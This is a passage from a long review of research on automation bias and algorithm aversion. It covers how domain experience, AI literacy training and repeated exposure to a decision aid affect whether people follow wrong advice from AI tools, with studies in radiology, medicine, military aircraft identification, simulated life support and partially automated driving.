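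People with moderate experience solved significantly more problems with the tool than by hand. The most experienced did about equally well either way, and the least experienced did worse with the tool. Allen and Choudhury explain this with two effects of domain experience. People get better at judging and using advice as they gain experience, but each extra year adds less than the one before. They also become more averse to advice, and experts are the most averse. Performance with the tool therefore improves with experience until another year's increase in aversion outweighs its gain in ability, and then declines.

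The tool's usage records fit this account. Both the newest and the most senior workers often handed a request back for manual repair when the tool had offered the right procedure. The newest workers tended to hand back the hard requests, which took their colleagues nine minutes longer on average. Senior workers handed back easy and hard requests alike, so difficulty was probably not their reason. Among the requests people attempted with the tool, success rose with experience. In interviews, senior staff said they understood how a change to one system could affect others and would have to answer for a crash. Several refused to run a procedure "blindly".

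The experiment may make this caution look worse than it is. The organisers made sure the right procedure was always on the list, and they counted a request handed back as a failure, although in ordinary work someone would then have fixed the problem by hand. A senior worker who accepts a half-hour delay to protect a key server may be making a good choice. Allen and Choudhury also inferred ability from success on attempted requests and did not count how many of the tool's errors each person caught. Their study therefore gives stronger evidence that experts reject good advice than that they detect more bad advice.

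Experience may also affect which source people prefer. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, compared 37 student military pilots with 37 operational pilots and navigators in a simulated ground-attack mission. A human controller on the ground and an AI-equipped drone each sent an image of a possible target, with a label giving the source's reliability, and the participant had five seconds to choose between them. When the two sources were equally reliable, both groups preferred the human, but the operational crews did so more often, 71% of the time. The researchers had predicted that the operational crews would prefer the AI.

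When the AI had the higher reliability, the operational crews still chose the human 28% of the time and the students 37%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all the trials where the reliability labels differed, the operational crews were more consistent in choosing the more reliable source. They therefore favoured the human but also paid more attention to the labels. This is weak evidence about catching errors, because the researchers had matched the images so that neither was the right answer. The operational crews were also 14 years older on average than the students, so age may explain some of the difference.

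### Errors that raise no alarm

The clearest evidence that experience does not always help concerns omission errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. A typical omission error in a cockpit is failing to notice that the aircraft has drifted from its planned altitude because the autopilot gave no alert, even though the altimeter shows the drift. Experienced pilots know how to read an altimeter, but they can still miss the drift if they don't look at it.

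Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the automation without consulting available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the automation anyway. Domain experience ought to help more with strong bias, because experts are better at interpreting conflicting evidence once they have looked at it. Experienced pilots have usually also spent more hours with autopilots that worked, and this system experience may have given them less reason to check. The finding doesn't show which explanation is right.

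Radiologists seem vulnerable to the same kind of error. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues, in which 10 readers looked at mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. When the tool missed a cancer, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less closely when using the tool. When the tool raised a false alarm, however, readers correctly cleared more of the healthy patients than they had without it, 39% instead of 21%. The low 21% suggests that these images looked suspicious to people too, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary images.

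According to AuntMinnie, the analysis covered 60 cases, and the tool was wrong in 28 of them. The report gives no results by experience, so it cannot show whether senior readers are any better at finding what a tool has missed. The senior residents in the vignette study did resist falsely low estimates of cancer risk, but a doctor can see and dispute an estimate of 10%, whereas an unmarked image gives the doctor no particular place to start checking. Most of the evidence that experience helps comes from explicit wrong suggestions, and it would be risky to assume the same benefit when a system flags nothing.

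### How hard the advice is to check

Residents in their fourth and fifth years resisted nearly all of the wrong advice they saw, while radiologists with 11 years of practice resisted less than half, but the two tasks were very different. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave the residents written findings, so someone had already seen and described the lesion. The wrong estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. A resident who reads a description typical of cancer next to a risk of 10% can find the contradiction in the text. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had to judge the image themselves, and the suggestion could influence what they saw as well as what they concluded.

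Checking was also harder in the IT experiment because the tool gave its suggestion as a short label, such as "Start AWS Cluster", and did not display the steps it would take. One worker with 13 years of experience said that the information needed to judge a procedure was not always available. Without that information, experts can't use most of what they know and have to rely on a general attitude of trust or distrust. Showing the steps might let senior staff accept more good advice without making them less careful, as Allen and Choudhury also suggest.

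People do not always use the evidence available to them. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation of an engine fire, also by Mosier and colleagues, in which 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of those using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. All were pilots, so basic competence at the task was not enough to prevent the error.

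### How often the advice is wrong

In many of these experiments, the aid was wrong far more often than an employer would tolerate. It erred 30% of the time in the mammography experiment's main set and about half the time in the vignette study. Scepticism helps when errors are this frequent, but it did much more harm in the IT experiment, where about 10% of top suggestions were wrong.

Experience, like a training course, can therefore reduce mistakes when a tool is often wrong and increase them when it is usually right. Suppose a senior worker catches 30 percentage points more of a tool's errors than a mid-career colleague, but also rejects 5 points more of its correct suggestions. The senior worker makes more mistakes overall if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, and fewer if it is wrong half the time. Two researchers studying this same pair of workers could reach opposite conclusions about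 the value of experience if one tested them with a good tool and the other with a bad one.

The error rate can also differ between a single aid's alarms and its all-clears. Kim and colleagues point out that about 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, so even accurate software will raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose software finds 90% of aneurysms and wrongly marks 10% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, it would raise 180 true alarms and 980 false ones, so 84% of its alarms would be wrong. Of the 8,840 people it cleared, only 20 would have an aneurysm. A neuroradiologist who doubts the alarms and trusts the all-clears is relying on the software sensibly but will still miss some of those 20 aneurysms.

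None of this shows how large the gap between experts and novices would be with an aid that fails once in several hundred cases. Experts might keep their advantage, or they might stop looking, as the pilots perhaps did. Experiments with 20 or 50 images can't answer this question, because an aid with a realistic error rate would probably make no errors in so few cases.

### Years of service and skill

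"Experienced" means very different things in these studies: 11 years of mammography in one and the last years of residency in another. The most experienced IT workers had ten years or more, but all of the volunteers were between 23 and 35 years old. Researchers also can't assign experience at random. People who stay in a specialty for a decade may have been better at it from the start, and the senior residents had completed a breast-imaging rotation as well as more years of training than the juniors.

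Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), measured skill directly. They asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany to judge whether the edges of wounds in photographs were macerated (softened by moisture). Each participant judged six photographs alone and then six with suggestions from an AI system. Half of the suggestions were wrong, and the researchers did not warn participants that the system could make mistakes.

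People with certified training in wound care accepted 29% of the wrong suggestions, and people without it accepted 46%. With other factors held constant, someone who got all six photographs right in the unaided round would accept wrong suggestions about 25 percentage points less often than someone who got none right. Age made little difference, with participants aged 40 or over accepting 40% of the wrong suggestions and younger ones 38%. Age is only a rough proxy for years of service, but this result is consistent with people resisting bad advice because of their skill at the task rather than their length of experience.

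This evidence is also limited because each person saw only three wrong suggestions, and the factors the researchers measured explained about 24% of the variation between people. Staff who seek out certification may have been more careful to begin with. Kücking and colleagues analysed only the wrong suggestions, so the trained group may also have been more sceptical of the right ones.

Experienced professionals can also have spent years working with an aid, during which their unaided skill may have declined. Knowledge of AI does not necessarily make up for weak skill at the task, since Sánchez notes that wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy. A hospital choosing someone to check an aid's output should therefore have candidates read one set of cases without the aid, and then another in which some of the aid's suggestions are wrong. The results would be a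 better guide than years of experience.

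## Does general knowledge of AI protect people from following bad advice?

General knowledge of AI may help people use automated advice somewhat better, but it does not reliably stop them from following bad advice. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still scored 14 percentage points lower when a chatbot's suggestions contained planted errors. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed wrong advice less than half as often as other people their age. The cadets also knew more about AI, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference. None of these experiments randomly assigned participants to receive AI training, so the size of any protection is unknown.

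General knowledge of AI probably doesn't give people much protection against bad advice. A doctor who knows that language models sometimes produce fluent but false diagnoses still needs medical knowledge to recognize that a particular diagnosis is false. Knowledge of AI could help indirectly by giving the doctor a reason to recheck the patient's blood test.

### The "little knowledge" hypothesis

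In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) proposed that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people learn about it. People who know nothing about AI distrust it and reject its advice. People who know a little believe they understand it but can't yet see its limits, so they rely on it too much. People who know a lot rely on it about as much as it deserves. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence.

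To test this, the researchers surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

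In eight of the nine experimental conditions, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

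Horowitz and Kahn's index of "AI background" measures exposure to AI more than understanding of it. Knowledge, tested with two quiz questions, made up a fifth of the index, and only 25 participants answered both questions correctly. Familiarity (whether people had heard or read about AI) and experience (programming and using applications they recognised as AI) made up two fifths each.

The table shows how often people would change their answer after advice from an AI, according to the researchers' statistical model, which holds other characteristics such as age and education constant.

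| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four measures have the predicted rise and fall, but the 16% for the combined index needs some care. If B is a person's score on the index, the model changes the logarithm of the odds of switching by:

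1.289B − 1.547B²

This expression is zero when B is 0, peaks at about 0.42 and then declines. The published 16% corresponds to a score of 1, but no participant scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as at the bottom of the scale. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so the upper end of the curve depends on relatively few people. The unadjusted averages also rise and fall, but they peak at a much lower score, near the average of 0.22.

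### Changing an answer is not an error

The advice was right about half the time, so a participant who changed an answer might have been correcting a mistake or making one. Suppose one group changes 20 answers in 100 and a better-informed group changes 25. If the five extra changes are all corrections, the second group is using the advice better, even though counting changes alone would make it look more biased.

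The same problem affects the interpretation of the two ends of the curve. Horowitz and Kahn treat the low switching rate among people with no AI background as aversion, and the low rate among people with the most background as appropriate reliance. Both labels may be right, but the rates are too similar to justify different labels without other evidence.

The study's appendix has better evidence. It reports the share of changes that went from a wrong answer to a right one rather than the reverse. Among participants who had done poorly in the practice rounds, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. At 50%, the changes did as much harm as good, but at nearly 70%, participants were evidently telling some of the good advice from the bad. This is the study's most encouraging result for teaching people about AI, but it is a correlation, and people who read about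 AI may also be more attentive or better at visual puzzles.

People who were worse at the task were also more likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got none of the practice rounds right did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. Most participants were not good at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would give 2.5.

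Advice that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers carries no information. Anyone with some skill at recognising the aircraft would have done best to ignore it, although the participants could not have known this. A person who rarely changes an answer therefore does well in this experiment but would do badly with an aid that is right 90% of the time.

### Cadets and the public

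In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. This time they counted errors, using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves.

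| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed the answer to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change the answer to follow right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Model's estimate of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice rounds only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. If about half of the advice was wrong, the public followed wrong advice in 143 of roughly 796 cases (18%), and the cadets in 20 of roughly 258 (8%). The model's estimates, which use only the rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age and sex, are nearly the same as these percentages.

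The higher figures are the better measure of how often a wrong recommendation misleads someone. They are still not complete miss rates, because they leave out people who had the wrong answer before the AI gave the same one. The number of cadet errors is also small. The 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

Because the rates of rejecting correct advice were similar, Kahn and colleagues concluded that whatever protects the cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. This conclusion is weaker than it looks because the study counted advice as followed only when a participant changed an answer to match it. A cadet whose initial answer was correct and matched the AI's advice had nothing to change, so the study seems to have counted that cadet as rejecting the advice.

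Many of the responses counted as rejections were probably agreements. If about half of the advice was right, the cadets would have rejected nearly 90% of the correct advice. But they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, so their own first answers should have matched most of it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that the cadets followed less bad advice, but little evidence about whether they undervalue good advice.

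### Does training explain the cadets' advantage?

West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and its theme for the 2024-25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training, both in AI and in making high-stakes decisions, probably made them more likely to use AI appropriately. But they say they cannot prove this, and there are several other possible explanations.

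The cadets chose a military career and the academy selected them, so attendance at West Point was not randomly assigned. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public group, and they all attended one American institution, while the public group came from nine countries. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 45% of them completed the survey for a small amount of course credit.

The surveys were also three years apart, since the public answered in 2022. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is fair about the task itself. But the study is about how people respond to an AI's advice, and three years of using chatbots and reading about their mistakes could have changed that. A public sample from 2025 might have been warier of the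 AI or more trusting.

Skill at the task may matter more than either of these. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who can see that the tail has the wrong shape has a better reason to keep an answer than someone who is guessing. Practice scores had no significant effect in the regression, a statistical model that adjusts for several differences at once, and the gap between the groups remained. However, five rounds give only a crude measure of skill. A person who guesses every time has an even chance of getting at least three right, so adjusting for practice scores may leave much of the real difference in skill unaccounted for.

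The result for AI background counts most against the idea that AI knowledge protected the cadets. Cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, compared with 0.25 for the public. If this difference explained their advantage, people with more AI background should have followed wrong advice less often. The regression found no detectable effect of AI background, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116). The coefficient for being a cadet was −0.937, which means a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than those of a member of the public with the same AI background, practice score, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

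The regression allows AI background to have only a straight-line effect, so if errors rise and then fall as people learn about AI, the fitted line could be flat. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets are further along this curve, where reliance becomes more appropriate. But the equation from the 2023 study gives a switching rate of about 24% or 25% at both groups' average scores, which can't account for a gap this large. The simple averages from that study peak earlier and fit the argument better. Either comparison is rough, because the two studies weighted the parts of the index differently.

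Some of the cadets' other responses do suggest good judgement. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions said that the adviser had been tested extensively, whereas this description made almost no difference to the public group. Paying attention to how well a system has been tested is sensible outside the experiment, although in it the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other one.

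The cadets were also more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and more doubtful of its accuracy. People who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points among the public, while those who disagreed led by 7 points among the cadets. West Point's teaching could have produced this combination, or the people who apply there might already hold these views. The academy could find out by giving its AI classes to a random half of a year group first and testing everyone before the other half took them.

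### Physicians after a course on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, involved training much closer to what an employer might offer. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary reference sources and optional suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original suggestions, while the rest received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases.

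Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Across all six cases, the first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group with unaltered suggestions and 76.1% of the time in the other group.

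The average effect is smaller than the effect on the cases with errors, because only half of the cases contained one. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. Use of the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop was probably even larger among those who read the wrong suggestions.

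The trial shows that physicians remained vulnerable to bad advice after the course, but it can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented almost half of the harm. They might equally have lost 14, as the trained physicians did, or even fewer if the course made its graduates more willing to consult the chatbot. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so the difference combines the loss of good advice with the harm done by bad advice. The same is true of the mammography experiment, in which more experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better.

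Medical students showed a similar weakness after a shorter lesson. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The chatbot was useful overall, and the students with the weakest initial answers gained the most.

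Students whose answers had improved and those whose answers had worsened both rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did. They noticed that it had changed their minds, but apparently couldn't tell whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues suggest combining such lectures with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion. Every student heard the lecture, so this study can't show what the lecture achieved either.

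Neither course, as described, included practice with a system that gives wrong answers and then shows that they were wrong. Such practice is a different kind of training from a general explanation of how AI fails.

### Showing physicians which answers to doubt

Another approach is to give physicians better information about each answer rather than teach them more about AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 physicians who already had AI training. They again used six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three cases contained deliberate errors.

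Half of the physicians saw only the suggestions. The others also saw two cues, which the researchers call nudges. The first gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that physicians would start with realistic expectations. The second gave a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for the specific case, based on the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

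Both groups had AI training, so the comparison shows what the cues added to it. The cues probably helped because they distinguished between cases. A general warning or a benchmark score applies equally to all six cases, whereas a red light on the fourth shows the physician which one to check more closely. The case-specific rating was the only part of either trial that gave physicians the kind of estimate they need for calibrated reliance.

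The two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT, so we can't subtract 7.6 from 14 and conclude that the cues remove about half of the harm. Qazi and colleagues also tested the two cues together, so the separate effect of the traffic light is unknown. The confidence interval extends down to an improvement of little more than a point.

The traffic light is also a decision aid that can be wrong. The researchers planted the errors rather than using ones ChatGPT had made unprompted, so the other three models had a good chance of spotting them. Language models may share some of the errors they make unprompted. If all four make the same mistake, the light will be green beside a wrong diagnosis, and physicians may check it even less carefully than they would without the light. A hospital that wants to use such a cue should test it on errors its own system has made.

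### What the law requires

The AI literacy requirement in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act became weaker in 2026. The original version, which applied from February 2025, required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". It adds that organisations need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. They must still consider people's technical knowledge, experience and training, and the context in which the system will be used.

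The regulation's preamble explains the change by saying that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. The European Union therefore gives its Commission and the member states a larger role in supporting AI literacy, for instance through training opportunities and published examples of how to comply.

An employer who gave staff a 20-hour course like the one in Pakistan would very probably satisfy the new Article 4. Physicians who took that course still scored 14 points lower when the AI's advice contained planted errors. The old Article 4 might not have prevented this either, since someone with good general AI literacy can still miss a wrong diagnosis. The amendment may therefore reduce safety less than it appears to. Its main disadvantage is that employers now have less reason to check whether the training worked.

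Article 26 is closer to what the experiments measure. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and with the necessary support. The consolidated text in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendment did not change this wording. Listing competence separately from training implies that a certificate of attendance is not enough, but the article does not specify how an employer should establish that an overseer is competent. An employer could reasonably use a test that mixes wrong advice with advice that is surprising but correct.

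The literacy duty in Article 4 is in force, but the competence duty that Article 26 places on employers has been postponed. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, the obligations for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

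For military systems, the main international text on the subject is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a political commitment rather than a treaty, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its training clause, under which states should train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand the capabilities and limitations "of those systems", so that they can make judgements suited to the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

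This requirement is more specific than general AI literacy. An officer who has learned how neural networks misclassify images would also need to know, for example, that the targeting system in use performs badly in fog. The West Point experiment can't show whether such knowledge helps, because all the cadets knew about their adviser was one line on how much testing it had had. The clause mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion. Its call for judgements suited to the context arguably covers both, but a military that trained its officers only to distrust AI could claim to be following the clause.

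## How does reliance change as people get used to one system?

People trust a system more the longer it works without a visible failure, and outside the laboratory they often also watch it less closely. Seeing it fail even once can make them much more careful. In one simulated control task, 20% of the operators who had never seen the decision aid fail followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had seen it fail once before. A general course on AI can't provide this experience, and ordinary work often doesn't either, because a good aid rarely fails.

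### A simulated life-support system

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a remote space capsule. The system controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. A red alarm then comes on, and the operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected part by hand. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red.

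A decision aid displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. The operator can check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after 10 seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to check. For the hardest ones, the operator also has to adjust the system and see how it responds. Meanwhile, the operator must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. Because each reading takes a click to open, researchers know which ones each operator opened before accepting a diagnosis.

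### Checking everything and still missing the error

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments using AutoCAMS. In the first, 56 engineering students learned to diagnose the faults by hand and passed a test. Fourteen then worked without an aid, while the other 42 had an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. For some, the aid gave only a diagnosis, for others it also listed the necessary actions, and for the rest it carried out those actions once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers had told everyone with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis.

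Eighteen of the 42 participants with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 participants identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. The error rate did not differ significantly between the three kinds of aid. Participants with an aid got nearly all of the other 18 faults right, while those without one got about 91% right. Over all 19 faults, participants got roughly 2% wrong with an aid and 9% wrong without, so the aids were still useful overall.

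Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong. The people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they had noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent about as long as usual.

While the aid worked properly, participants opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this figure stayed stable. They cut back only on readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues regard as a sensible way to save effort. Checks were less complete when they took more work. Participants completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. People whose aid did the repairs for them were the most likely to skip the test adjustments.

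### What one earlier failure changed

The second experiment had 88 participants, all using the aid that also carried out repairs. They saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one. Half of each group had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The table shows how many followed the critical wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
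|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The difference between the two rows is statistically significant, but it is based on only 11 errors, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors. Six people made an error after 5 correct diagnoses, and five did after 20. The experiment doesn't show that operators become more error-prone as they get used to an aid, although two hours may be too short for that to happen.

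Manzey and colleagues also followed trust and checking over time in the two groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses. Among people who had seen no failure, trust rose during the first three half-hour blocks. An early failure made trust drop sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. People who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and neither group's checking changed significantly during the session. The failure had a more lasting effect on checking than on reported trust, so an employer who relied on a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the effect had worn off.

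### Three routes to a commission error

In the second experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as the participant accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis. The researchers then asked which readings the person had opened and what they had shown. The 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had got there in three ways:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- One had opened them all and could describe the contradiction, but had discounted it and couldn't clearly explain why.
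- Four had opened them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was actually much too low.

Manzey and colleagues call the last of these a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. But the three people who gave mistaken reports may have worked out their answer from the aid's diagnosis instead of remembering the reading, because the fault it wrongly diagnosed would have left the nitrogen flow normal. The timings from the first experiment make inattention more likely, since people who missed the error did not slow down over readings that contradicted the aid. There were too few cases to establish how common each explanation is.

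Each route probably needs a different remedy. A reminder to open the readings could help the first six people, but the other five had already opened them, and a log of their clicks would have shown a perfect check. People who look at the readings without taking them in might do better if they had to enter a key reading before confirming the diagnosis. That wouldn't help people who know about the contradiction and follow the aid anyway. They may need practice in resolving such conflicts or clearer authority to overrule the aid.

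### The two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues explain these changes with two feedback loops. In the first, each correct diagnosis raises the operator's trust a little, and the operator puts slightly less effort into checking. Because the aid is usually right, checking less does no harm, and the saved effort rewards the operator for it. The second loop is much stronger. It starts with a failure, which lowers trust and increases checking. *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's shorter report of the second experiment, compares the first loop to "learned carelessness".

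The evidence is better for the second loop than for the first. A single failure clearly reduced trust, and people who had seen one checked more and made fewer errors. Successes raised trust, and in the first experiment people gradually stopped opening the less important readings. But they kept opening the necessary ones, and more successes did not lead to more errors.

If about 20 successes make up for one failure, trust should hold steady when an aid is wrong about once in 21 cases, or about 5% of the time. An aid that is wrong 1% of the time averages 99 correct diagnoses for each wrong one, so trust has ample time to recover before the next failure. This is a rough estimate from one group's trust ratings, but it suggests that trust will tend to rise with any aid accurate enough for an employer to want.

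### Why most operators have seen no failure

The effect of a first failure matters in practice because many operators will never have seen one. If an aid is wrong in a share e of cases, and its errors are independent of each other, the probability that an operator has met no errors after n cases is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, about 82% of operators who have seen 20 diagnoses have seen no error (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The table gives the share for other error rates and lengths of experience.

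| Aid's error rate | After 20 cases | After 100 cases | After 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

If the error rates from the second AutoCAMS experiment applied to a workforce that had seen 20 diagnoses from the 1% aid, about 18% of workers would follow the next wrong diagnosis, only slightly fewer than the 20% among people who had never experienced a failure.

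The real position is probably worse, because operators learn only from errors they notice or hear about later. An error they miss looks like a success and raises their trust further. Suppose operators catch 40% of the aid's errors and never find out about the rest. They would then know of errors in only 0.4% of cases, and after 100 cases 67% of them would believe that the aid had never been wrong, instead of 37%.

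An aid's errors may also cluster under particular conditions. If an aid fails only when one rare sensor fault occurs, operators at a plant that has never had that fault will never have seen the aid fail, however long they have worked there. Employers can't count on ordinary work to show operators what a failure looks like, which is the main reason to introduce failures deliberately in training.

### Drivers over weeks of use

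Studies of drivers support the first loop more strongly than AutoCAMS does. Partially automated cars steer and control their speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 drivers who each spent four weeks using a Volvo with Pilot Assist, one such system. The researchers collected the data between 2016 and 2019 and divided the drivers into three groups because Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during that time.

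Drivers in the first two groups were more likely to do something else while using Pilot Assist, such as handle a phone or eat, in the last two weeks than in the first two weeks. They were also more likely to have both hands off the wheel. The third group did these things often from the start. Drivers in that group were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a summary by IIHS, the American insurance institute that helped run the study.

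The third group's introduction to Pilot Assist may have contributed to this. The researchers had emphasised the system's limits to the first two groups, but its possible benefits to the third. However, the third group had newer software. Its members may also have been more easily distracted, since they held a phone for 9% of their highway driving, compared with less than 2% in the other groups. The study can't separate these explanations.

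Drivers also get used to the safeguards. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people new to partial automation as they used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. Over time, they spent more time looking away from the road and set off more first-stage attention reminders. But they also responded faster, so fewer reminders escalated into stronger warnings. They had evidently learned how long they could look away before a warning became serious. Learning how the reminders work is a form of system experience, but it doesn't help a driver predict when the steering might fail.

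Experience may have some benefits too. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) used data from everyday driving and found that drivers new to partial automation took longer over dashboard tasks than experienced ones, possibly because they didn't yet know the controls. They also found that people did other things at the wheel more often when the automation was on than when it was available but off.

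The closest match to the second AutoCAMS experiment is a simulator study, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). In it, 45 people made five 25-minute drives over about two weeks. For 22 of them, the automation handled everything. The other 23 met five situations in each drive that it couldn't handle. Four seconds before it switched off, they got a warning to take over. Near the end of the last drive, the automation didn't slow down for a construction barrier and gave no warning.

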